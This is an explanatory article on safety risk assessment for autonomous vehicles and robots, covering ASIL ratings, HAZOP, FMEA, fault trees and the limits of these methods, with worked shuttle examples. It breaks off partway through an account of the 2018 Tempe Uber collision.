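# Risk assessment for autonomous systems: why existing methods fall short and what a holistic safety assessment would require

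## How do engineers normally assess the safety of a machine?

Risk assessment is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out what harm a machine could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the makers have done enough to prevent it. They do this before the machine goes into service and again when its design or use changes. The methods come from industries where a mistake can kill people, such as chemicals, aerospace and nuclear power, and carmakers adopted them later. In most of these settings, a trained person watched the machine and could step in when something went wrong.

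Autonomous systems remove the human operator or move them some distance away. These systems sense, interpret, decide and act without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, crewless ships, delivery drones and mobile warehouse robots. Manufacturers and regulators still assess these machines largely with the older methods.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wet floor on which someone could slip and break a hip. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something sets it off, and how far people can still avoid or limit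 the harm.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. It is never zero, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, given the current values of their society. An engineer who calls a machine safe is therefore making a partly social judgement, and the same residual risk might be tolerable in a quarry but not in a playground.

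Engineers usually assess a machine's safety in six steps. They describe the system, find its hazards, rate them, set requirements to address them, verify that the finished machine meets those requirements, and accept or reject the remaining risk. In practice they repeat the steps several times, because they often change the design after rating a hazard.

### Describing the system

An imaginary driverless shuttle carries eight passengers between a town's railway station and its hospital. It has a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), a top speed of 40 km/h, and no steering wheel. The shuttle stops when a component reports a fault or when the software cannot classify an object ahead with enough confidence. A remote operator can talk to the passengers and let the shuttle continue after a stop, but does not drive it. *WATonoBus* (2023) describes a real shuttle of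 this kind, whose developers assessed it with fault trees (covered below) and with STPA, a newer analysis based on a model of who controls what.

Engineers start describing a machine by setting its boundary. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) worked through the early steps of an assessment for the US road safety agency NHTSA, using a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They first listed the system's components, its interactions with everything outside it, its functions, and their assumptions about its use. The shuttle's boundary would include its brakes and lidar but not the pedestrians and town traffic lights it has to deal with.

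An autonomous machine also needs an account of how it gets from sensor readings to movement. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe it as a repeating cycle of four stages:

- **Sense.** The machine measures properties of its surroundings. The shuttle's lidar returns a cloud of distances.
- **Understand.** Software turns the measurements into something more abstract. A cluster of points becomes a person, two metres from the kerb and walking towards it. Measured and derived properties together make up the machine's world model.
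- **Decide.** Software picks a course of action that serves the machine's purpose, here to slow down.
- **Act.** The brakes apply. The shuttle's new position and the pedestrian's reaction change the scene, and the next round of sensing picks up the difference.

Developers can build the middle stages with conventional software, machine learning (software that learns a task from examples), or both.

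Machines that operate without human control are not new. London's Docklands Light Railway runs trains automatically and has a good safety record, which McDermid and colleagues attribute to surroundings that its operators largely control. Physical barriers restrict access to the tracks, and a signalling system governs where trains may go. A car on an open road has neither protection. Children, cyclists and delivery vans can enter its path, and parked vehicles hide some of them from view. The car's goal is also only partly specified. An instruction such as "Drive from York to London" leaves out nearly all the decisions needed on the way. A human driver makes these without being told, but in an autonomous car the developers have left them to the machine. For this reason, McDermid and colleagues narrow their definition to systems that work in complex, changing or only partly observable settings,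 towards objectives that people can state only in part.

Developers respond by limiting the machine to an operating domain, the set of conditions they designed it for, including place, weather, speed and traffic. Road-vehicle engineers call this the operational design domain, or ODD. The shuttle's ODD might be one named route of four kilometres, at up to 40 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, with no snow on the road. If heavy snow starts, the shuttle has left its operating domain, and the design has to provide for that too, in this case by making the shuttle stop. Engineers call a stable stopped state like this a minimal risk condition.

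### Finding the hazards

Once they have a description of the machine, engineers look for ways it could do harm. One established technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. Under the current standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a study leader guides a team from several disciplines through the design part by part. The team applies a fixed list of guide words to each part, using each word to ask how the part could depart from what its designers intended. The list is meant to help the team think of possibilities they might otherwise miss.

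Becker and colleagues used seven guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. They applied these to the 24 functions of the lane-centring system and identified 153 malfunctions. Of those, 113 could lead to a hazard at the level of the whole car, and nearly all of them fell into a few types, such as steering too little or too much.

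For example, the team might apply the guide word *intermittent* to one function of the shuttle, "detect people in the path". The software detects a pedestrian, loses her for half a second behind a signpost, then detects her again. The shuttle begins to brake, releases, and brakes again too late. The team writes down the deviation, its possible causes and the resulting hazard, a collision with a pedestrian. Under the guide word *more than intended*, the software reports a person where there is only a drifting plastic bag, the shuttle brakes hard, and a standing passenger falls.

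### Rating a hazard

Some hazards deserve far more effort than others, so engineers rate each one to decide how much it gets. The car industry's rating scheme is in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. The part that contains the rating method, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is still in force, though ISO has marked it for revision. The standard defines harm more narrowly than the general guide does. Schildbach (2018) notes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard counts injury to people but not damage to property, including the car itself.

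The raters combine a hazard with a situation in which it could matter and classify the pair on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
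| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure means how often the vehicle is in the situation, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Controllability means the chance that the people involved, including those outside the vehicle, can still avert the harm. The three classes lead through a table to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Schildbach gives a shortcut that reproduces the table. If no class is zero, add the three numbers:

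S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; 6 or less → QM

QM stands for quality management, and it means that ordinary good engineering is enough. A zero on any scale also gives QM.

If the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian at 40 km/h, the impact could kill, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because people in a town centre are near the vehicle's path for much more than a tenth of its operating time. Controllability is C3 because there is no driver to brake, and a pedestrian who has already stepped out may have no time to jump clear. The ratings add up to 10, which gives the hazard ASIL D. If the developers cap the speed at 20 km/h, the raters might argue for S2, which would lower the sum to 9 and the level to ASIL C.

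The rating measures how bad a malfunction would be, not how often the brakes or sensors actually fail. The standard then uses the rating to set how rare malfunctions must be. *Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore calls the estimate of probability in ISO 26262 implicit, because severity, exposure and controllability stand in for an explicit calculation of risk.

A hazard's rating can depend heavily on the situation, so engineers rate it in every relevant situation and keep the highest result. In the lane-centring study, the hazard of steering too little and drifting out of the lane was rated ASIL B for an attentive driver with steering assistance and ASIL D once the car drove itself. Becker and colleagues always assigned C3 at the two highest levels of automation, since such a vehicle may have no steering wheel. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled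 Depot Autonomy System*, rated driverless delivery vans guided around a depot by sensors mounted in the building. The requirement that those sensors detect obstacles was rated QM for slow vans in an area closed to pedestrians. The rating rose to ASIL A with faster vans and to ASIL C with faster vans among pedestrians.

### From a rating to a design

For each rated hazard, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement with the same ASIL as the hazard. The shuttle's goal would be that the vehicle must brake for a person in its path, rated ASIL D. Engineers then split the goal into requirements for particular parts, and each requirement takes the highest ASIL of any goal it serves. If two independent parts can each meet a requirement alone, the standard lets developers build them to lower levels than a single part would need.

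ISO/IEC rank protective measures in a fixed order. The first is to design the hazard out, for example by lowering the shuttle's top speed. Guards and protective devices come second, and information for users, such as a warning sticker on the shuttle's door, comes last. They use this order because even a good guard can fail and people do not always follow instructions.

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is a rare complete example of an analysis that companies normally keep confidential. The vehicle is an unmanned truck that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways, following a lead vehicle at no more than 12 km/h. Like the shuttle, it stops as a fallback, in a mode called Safe Halt. The goal of keeping the truck from crossing the shoulder marking was at first rated ASIL D, so the sensors,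 control software and steering all had to meet that level. The team then added a separate requirement that limits how far the wheels can turn. A truck with limited steering drifts into traffic slowly enough for other drivers to react, which improved the controllability class. The original goal fell to ASIL B, and the new steering requirement was rated ASIL D instead. Detecting obstacles on the shoulder needed only QM, because people can generally avoid a collision at such a low speed.

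Engineers analyse a design in two directions to find faults that could violate a safety goal. Bottom-up methods start from a known cause and look for its effects, while top-down methods start from an effect and look for its causes. According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), ISO 26262 recommends or requires a combination of the two, depending on the ASIL.

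The standard bottom-up method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. The analyst lists every part or function, writes down each way it could fail, and follows the consequences upward to the whole machine. The result is a long table, of which two rows for the shuttle's lidar might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the shuttle | Safeguard | Severity × occurrence × detection |
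|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no data | Corroded connector | Camera alone must detect people | Software registers the silence and stops the vehicle | 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 |
| Repeats its last scan | Processor fault | Lidar misses anyone who has since stepped out | Comparison with camera images | 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 |

The product in the last column is the risk priority number. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes calculating it as the final step of the method. Analysts commonly score each factor from 1 to 10, and a fault that is hard to notice gets a high detection score. The scores here are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The frozen scan happens less often than the dead sensor but ranks higher because it is harder to notice. A real table is much longer. For lane centring alone, Becker and colleagues recorded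 53 failure modes and 211 faults that could cause them.

Fault trees work in the opposite direction, from an accident back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner. The analyst writes the accident at the top and lists what could cause it, then does the same for each cause until only basic failures remain. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

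For the shuttle, the top event is "does not brake for a person in the path". Under it, an OR gate joins two branches: either the shuttle fails to detect the person, or the brake controller fails. Detection fails only if the lidar and the camera are both out of action, so an AND gate joins those two. Suppose that each sensor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about once in 14 months of continuous running. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sensors fail in the same hour is

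10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once in a hundred million hours. Suppose also that the brake controller fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour. For events this rare, an OR gate simply adds the probabilities:

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Analysts also identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident. In this tree, one cut set is the lidar and camera failing together, and the other is the brake controller failing alone. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, and here it accounts for ten elevenths of the total. The multiplication assumes that the two sensors fail independently. A splash of mud that covers both would violate that assumption, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) has a separate procedure for modelling failures with a common cause.

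The ASIL sets a target for this result. Schildbach gives the permitted rate of random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 per billion hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) for ASIL D, and ten times that for ASIL C and B. The shuttle's failure rate is eleven times the ASIL D limit. A second, independent brake controller would make that branch negligible but leave the design right at the limit, so a careful team would also look for better sensors. Software has no equivalent target because its errors come from faulty specifications or coding mistakes, not from wear or random failure. ISO 26262 therefore controls how developers specify, write and check software, with stricter requirements at higher ASILs.

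### Verifying and accepting

Engineers picture design and verification as a letter V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, the team builds the hardware and software at the bottom, and tests proceed up the right side, with each level checking the system against the requirements opposite it. In a test near the bottom, for example, a technician unplugs the shuttle's lidar and times how long the software takes to detect the failure. In a test near the top, the complete vehicle drives along a closed street while a dummy slides out from behind a parked van.

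A manufacturer's safety board, a regulator or both usually decide whether to accept a machine by comparing its residual risk with what is tolerable. Under ISO 26262, a developer who has met the standard's recommendations has dealt with unreasonable risk. Becker and colleagues stress that the product still carries some risk, though what remains is acceptable by industry standards. In some sectors, the developer must also set out the whole safety argument and its evidence in a document called a safety case.

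If the remaining risk is too high, engineers revise the design. ISO/IEC caution that a measure chosen to reduce one risk should not create another intolerable one. The shuttle's stopping response needs to be checked for this, because it protects the pedestrian in front but may leave the shuttle and its eight passengers in a traffic lane just beyond a bend. *Automated vehicles* (2026) observes that even a stop on the road shoulder may not stay safe as the surrounding traffic changes, and suggests defining the operating domain so that a vehicle drives only where it could also stop at acceptable risk. For the shuttle, that could mean a different route to the hospital.

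## Why do the established methods fall short for autonomous systems?

The established methods rest on assumptions that engineers seldom write down, because a trained person at the controls usually made up for any gaps. Seven of these assumptions, stated in the first seven headings below, fail at least partly without that person. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) traced several of them to the definitions in three standards: ISO 26262, which contains the ASIL ratings; ISO 21448, a newer companion to it; and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

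### A broken part starts the accident

FMEA and fault trees both trace accidents to parts that fail, and the vocabulary of ISO 26262 has the same basis. Koopman and Widen summarise the standard's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or a departure from the design intent. They point out that the definition rests on the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

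An autonomous machine can injure someone even when every part works. Suppose the shuttle is driving into a low winter sun on a wet road. The camera and lidar work and the software runs as written, but the software classifies a pedestrian in a pale raincoat as glare and spray. The FMEA has no row for the resulting accident because no component failed.

The car industry's first fix was ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its central term is functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification, where the developers never said what the vehicle should do, or a performance limit, such as a sensor's range. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. For the shuttle, the insufficiency is the software's poor performance in glare, and the triggering condition is low sun on a wet road.

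Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the design or narrow the operating domain, for example by adding a radar to the shuttle or keeping it in its garage for the hour after sunrise. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and test driving, and stop when they judge that the remaining ones pose no unreasonable risk.

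That judgement needs a criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several that the standard permits, such as a risk no greater than that of the system being replaced, or a risk as low as reasonably practicable. Developers then turn the chosen criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

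The two standards cover different causes of failure, and some problems involve both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin. It places hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and interference from the environment, such as fog, under ISO 21448. Its last category covers combinations, which often involve both standards. For example, a slightly misaligned lidar might be harmless on a clear day but dangerous in fog. If one team assesses the misalignment and another assesses the fog, each could reasonably accept the risk it assessed and miss the danger of the combination.

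### The specification is complete

Verification compares a machine with its requirements, so it can only be as good as those requirements. A HAZOP is limited in a similar way, because analysts can't apply its guide words until someone has worked out what the designers intend, and nobody has fully done that for a drive from York to London.

This gap also exists inside the machine, in its learned perception. Engineers cannwrite down everything that makes part of an image a pedestrian, so they train a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until it gives the right answers on a large set of labelled examples. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), from the German institute Fraunhofer IESE, concludes that such a component has no sound and complete specification. Engineers also lack adequate means to analyse what it has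 learned.

ISO 21448 allows for missing requirements, but Koopman and Widen object that it still relies on developers finding enough of them before release. This may be impossible if the hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many situations that are each very rare. Suppose 10,000 kinds of odd situation could make the shuttle fail, and it meets each kind once in ten million hours. Together they occur once in every 1,000 hours. A test programme of 5,000 hours would reveal about five of them, and fixing all five would remove one two-thousandth of the risk.

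The standards control conventional software through tables of prescribed working methods. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that the standards bodies could simply write new tables for machine learning, because the existing tables include no required level of effectiveness against which to compare the new methods.

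If engineers instead apply the numerical targets for hardware, learned software falls far short of them. At SIL 4, the highest level in general industrial use, a safety function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of networks on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. The comparison is a little harsh, since one wrong classification rarely causes an accident. The shuttle examines the scene many times a second, and a second sensor may detect a pedestrian whom the first one misses. Still, the figures show that a learned component cannot meet the highest safety requirement alone. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend designs that shift responsibility for safety to simpler supervising software.

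The usual ranking of protective measures, which puts inherently safe design first, creates the same difficulty for factory robots. For a robot arm that works beside people, inherently safe design means limiting its speed and force at all times, which makes it less productive. Slowing the arm only when someone is near would reduce productivity less, but the safety function must then detect people and predict their movements. Adler and Klaes note that every such function contains assumptions about its surroundings, and that engineers struggle to list them all. For example, engineers who did not think of bicycles may give a mobile robot in an open work yard an evasive manoeuvre that is wrong for a cyclist.

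### A person can take control

ISO 26262 includes a human directly in its calculation through the controllability rating. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the rating's classes assume an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to a vehicle without one.

The usual workaround is to give every hazard the worst controllability class, C3, as Becker and colleagues did at the two highest levels of automation. Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, warned that this produces very conservative ratings and could make vehicles needlessly expensive. Fixing controllability at 3 also discards information, because the sum then depends only on severity and exposure. Any potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation comes out at ASIL D, so a shuttle with a thoroughly tested backup system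 gets the same rating as one with no backup. Controllability keeps some meaning without a driver, because people outside the vehicle can still react. Stolte and colleagues relied on this when they limited the steering of their roadworks truck.

Shinde and colleagues would keep the scale and add two measures. Predictability is how well pedestrians and other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a move. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state, in time and without creating new hazards. Its four classes range from T0, a seamless, fully redundant handover, to T3, no workable fallback.

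A vehicle's design and its road tests can support different classes. Suppose the shuttle's design supports T1, a reliable fallback with reduced performance, because the shuttle can pull over if its main computer fails. On a narrow bridge along the route, it can only stop in its lane, and tests there support no better than T2. If the gap is one class, the developers must qualify their claim, test further or remove the bridge from the operating domain. If the gap is two classes, the claim is invalid unless they change the design or the domain.

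The classes depend on the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval, so a few good trials do not count for much. Ten successful stops out of ten show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 74%. The proposal is still a framework without field results, and the pass marks for each class have yet to be set for different vehicles and conditions.

Autonomous systems also still involve people, as remote operators, supervisors and repairers. Engineers predict how often people will make mistakes in a task with a family of methods called human reliability assessment. In August 2022, thirty specialists from industry, universities and regulators discussed these methods at the IWASS workshop in Dublin. According to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, the methods may suit simple, repetitive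 tasks, but people working with autonomous systems will no longer do those tasks. The shuttle's remote operator has nothing to do for hours and then has to decide, from a video picture, whether the vehicle may move again. The workshop participants saw newer methods, based on how people think, as a suitable foundation. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* that participants at the 2024 meeting were still calling for the human error models to be adapted.

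Relying on a driver can remove a hazard from the analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software incorrectly identifies a similar road nearby as the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

They rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2. The ratings sum to 6, which gives QM, so ISO 26262 requires nothing beyond ordinary good engineering. ISO 21448 still requires the developers to evaluate the remaining risk, because the hazard's severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that every AI component used for perception needs a SOTIF analysis, whatever its ASIL. Where that analysis finds a hazard, they would also apply ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles that covers training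 data, testing and monitoring in use.

The evidence is a single worked example in which the remaining risk is assumed, not measured, to be too high. The argument does not depend on how high that risk is. A QM rating means that a malfunction would pose little risk, but it does not cover errors a component might make without malfunctioning. In a driverless car the same hazard would be rated C3 and rise to ASIL A, so this particular gap is widest in cars that still have a driver. Driverless vehicles can still have the gap, because low speed or rare exposure can lead to a QM rating, as it did for obstacle detection on the roadworks truck and in the closed depot.

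### Someone else keeps the machine inside its operating domain

Engineers have traditionally shown that a machine is safe within stated conditions and relied on the operator to keep it within them. A pilot, for example, is expected not to take off in extreme weather. Koopman and Widen find this division of labour in UL 4600's definition of a safety case, which was adopted from a British defence standard and covers "a given application in a given environment". With no operator, the machine has to enforce the limits itself. It must not set out in unsuitable conditions, and it must detect when conditions change during a trip and respond acceptably when a sudden downpour puts it outside its limits.

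Koopman and Widen consider noticing the change even harder than stopping safely. If snow begins to fall on the shuttle's route, the shuttle has to detect it with the same camera and lidar that the snow impairs. A subtler problem is that learned software may have no way to detect that its training lacked something important. In their example, the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, so the software fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. The shuttle's rule of stopping when its confidence is low would not help if the software were wrong with high confidence.

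McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays within its intended domain, and their assessment process has a separate phase for operation outside it. The IWASS participants also wanted developers to define and assess what the machine does after leaving its domain, and noted that stopping is not always the safest response.

### Failures are independent

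The shuttle's fault tree gave a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for losing the lidar and the camera together, on the assumption that each sensor fails independently at 10⁻⁴ per hour. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as a splash of mud or a surge in a shared power supply. These shared failures occur at a rate of

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The other 95% of failures must coincide by chance, which adds (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 500 times the original figure. A double failure is now expected once every 200,000 hours instead of once every hundred million. For a fleet of 100 shuttles in continuous service, that is about once every twelve weeks.

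The correction also changes what the engineers should fix. In the original tree, the brake controller accounted for ten elevenths of the risk, so adding a second controller was the obvious fix. With shared causes included, the total risk is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the brake controller contributes 2% of it. To bring the shared failures alone down to the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the engineers would have to reduce the proportion of sensor failures that have a shared cause from one in twenty to one in ten thousand.

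Existing methods for common causes, such as the one in NASA's handbook, can handle this arithmetic. In an autonomous system, the shared causes are difficult to find, and it is difficult to estimate how common they are, particularly when they lie in the surroundings or in learned software. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a simulator test of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The testers mostly injected one sensor fault at a time, since simultaneous faults are rare in traffic, but they injected two at once when one condition would cause both. Strong light, for instance, overexposes the camera and shortens the lidar's range.

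Learned perception makes shared errors likely even when the sensors themselves are healthy. Two networks that learn the same task tend to find the same examples difficult, and neither can learn from examples that nobody collected. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, worked out what this does to the benefit of a second network. If each network errs with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 for none, 1 for errors that always coincide), the probability that both are wrong is approximately

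ρp + p².

The first term is the covariance of the errors, ρp(1 − p), simplified because p is small. The second is the product for independent failures. With ρ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives the same 5 × 10⁻⁶ as the shuttle's corrected tree.

The measured correlations were far higher than 0.05. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Using different architectures or random starting values made almost no difference, while training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to 0.58. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, separate training images lowered it only from 0.73 to about 0.65. At a correlation of 0.6, when the first network is wrong, the second is right only about four times in ten.

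The team also tried to make the networks' errors independent. Training that penalised shared mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made each network less accurate. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These were simple networks and toy images, and a real camera and lidar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the figures do not apply to vehicles. Even so, the results are a reason to require developers to demonstrate independence. Proving a low enough correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

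### Engineers can accept hazards one at a time

According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers in practice list the hazards, analyse each one and reduce it until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk. They consider the vehicle safe once they have dealt with every hazard on the list. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or to examine how unrelated hazards affect one another.

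The combined risk can matter even when every safety goal meets its limit. Suppose the shuttle has 50 safety goals at ASIL D, and hardware failures violate each one at exactly the permitted rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If those failures are separate events, the combined rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, fifty times what the standard allows for any one goal. A fleet of a thousand such shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would violate a safety goal about twice a year. The shuttle also has no human driver, who would prevent some of the resulting accidents.

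UL 4600 comes closer to assessing total risk. Its criterion is whether the risk of the whole product is acceptable, and it strongly recommends adding the individual risks together. It also covers damage to property and the environment and harm to animals, whereas ISO 26262 covers only injury to people. Koopman and Widen also see a weakness in UL 4600: the people who write the safety case have considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means in it.

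A total risk figure still leaves out any loss that nobody has listed. Both ISO standards concentrate on crashes and dangerous vehicle movements. If a shuttle stops as designed and blocks an ambulance, it hits nobody, but Koopman and Widen would still count the delay as a loss. They therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which would limit total risk.

### The machine stays as it was at release

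Carmakers presume that a vehicle is safe when series production begins. If a safety defect appears later, they treat it as a mistake in development or manufacturing and may have to recall the vehicle. Koopman and Widen trace this view to ISO 26262 and find that ISO 21448 only softens it. The newer standard provides for improvements as new hazards emerge, but it still calls for the vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk on its first day.

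An autonomous vehicle may change after its makers have assessed it. They can replace its software remotely overnight, and a network retrained to handle cyclists better may become worse at recognising wheelchairs. Morozov and colleagues report that specialists at the 2024 workshop welcomed such updates as a way to improve vehicles steadily but also saw risks to stability and security. The specialists called for rigorous automated testing and continuous verification. Systems that keep learning in service are harder to assess, because their past behaviour is a poor guide to their future behaviour.

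The shuttle's surroundings can also change while its code stays the same, as when a town introduces electric scooters or repaints its crossings. UL 4600 deals with such changes more fully than the two ISO standards. It requires developers to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and to feed experience from the field back into the design. Schneider and colleagues would go further and have the machine assess some of its own risk while it operates, since it can then measure many things that developers cannot know in advance.

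### Adapt the methods or replace them?

Participants in the 2022 workshop held that the foundations of risk assessment for autonomous systems "will generally not differ much" from those for conventional ones. They expected the usual sequence of finding hazards, developing scenarios and estimating frequencies and consequences to still work. In their view, current methods are a good starting point, particularly with new guide words, and new methods should be used alongside them. They also pointed to useful data that analysts often neglect, such as the nuclear industry's long experience with control rooms.

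McDermid and colleagues agree that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems. Engineers still need, for example, to look for single points of failure and remove them or limit their effects, because hardware faults such as a corroded lidar connector occur in the same way with or without a human driver.

Both sources also concede that the established methods may fall short. The IWASS participants suspected that working through every relevant scenario might become almost impossible, and asked whether scenario-based methods were still applicable. The 2019 and 2021 workshops had gone further, concluding that many existing methods were inadequate and did not model hardware, software and people together. McDermid and colleagues accept that the long-established model of failure, in which a defect causes a wrong internal state and then wrong behaviour, needs reconsidering for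 autonomy and machine learning. FMEA and fault trees assume a similar chain of cause and effect.

Completed assessments suggest that established methods can be adapted to autonomous systems under favourable conditions. Pandey and colleagues assessed their driverless depot with the procedure that Stolte and colleagues had used for the roadworks truck, applying four guide words to each function and identifying eight hazards. In both projects the established method produced ratings and usable requirements. But the truck moved very slowly, and the depot's operators could keep pedestrians out, so the projects are much weaker evidence for using the same approach on an open town street.

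None of these critics suggests abandoning established methods such as FMEA for conventional components such as brakes. Schneider and colleagues write that established methods and standards "do not live up to this task", but they propose moving only part of the assessment into operation. Koopman and Widen want new definitions but say that existing techniques for finding and analysing hazards remain applicable. Adler and Klaes would replace the fixed tables of measures with a structured argument for each system, but only where AI is concerned.

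The two sides disagree mainly about what a developer can conclude from a completed analysis. Those who would adapt the methods expect that, with enough additions, a team can work through its hazards, meet the requirements and declare the machine acceptably safe before release. Their critics doubt that any list of hazards will be complete enough for that, and want the conclusion to depend on an explicit argument and on monitoring in service. On the evidence above, the critics have the stronger case for machines in open surroundings. Engineers can include shared causes in a fault tree and add rows to an FMEA, but neither step shows how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered.

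They also disagree about whether to extend the existing standards or rewrite them. Shinde and colleagues chose to extend controllability so that companies could keep their existing processes. Koopman and Widen object to this kind of approach because a company interested only in compliance will read an old definition in whichever way costs it least. But if the standards were rewritten, companies would have to retrain their engineers and regulators would have to accept the results. The IWASS participants wanted clear criteria for deciding when an existing method is adequate and when a project needs a new one, but found that nobody had yet developed them.

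## What have real incidents shown that the assessments missed?

Most criticisms of the established methods come from definitions and worked examples. Accidents provide a way to check these criticisms, because investigators can sometimes reconstruct what happened almost second by second. They have done so for two serious collisions between autonomous cars and pedestrians in the United States, and did not trace the injuries to a failed component in either case.

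### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving at about 70 km/h. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

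The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. With full braking, the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
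| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

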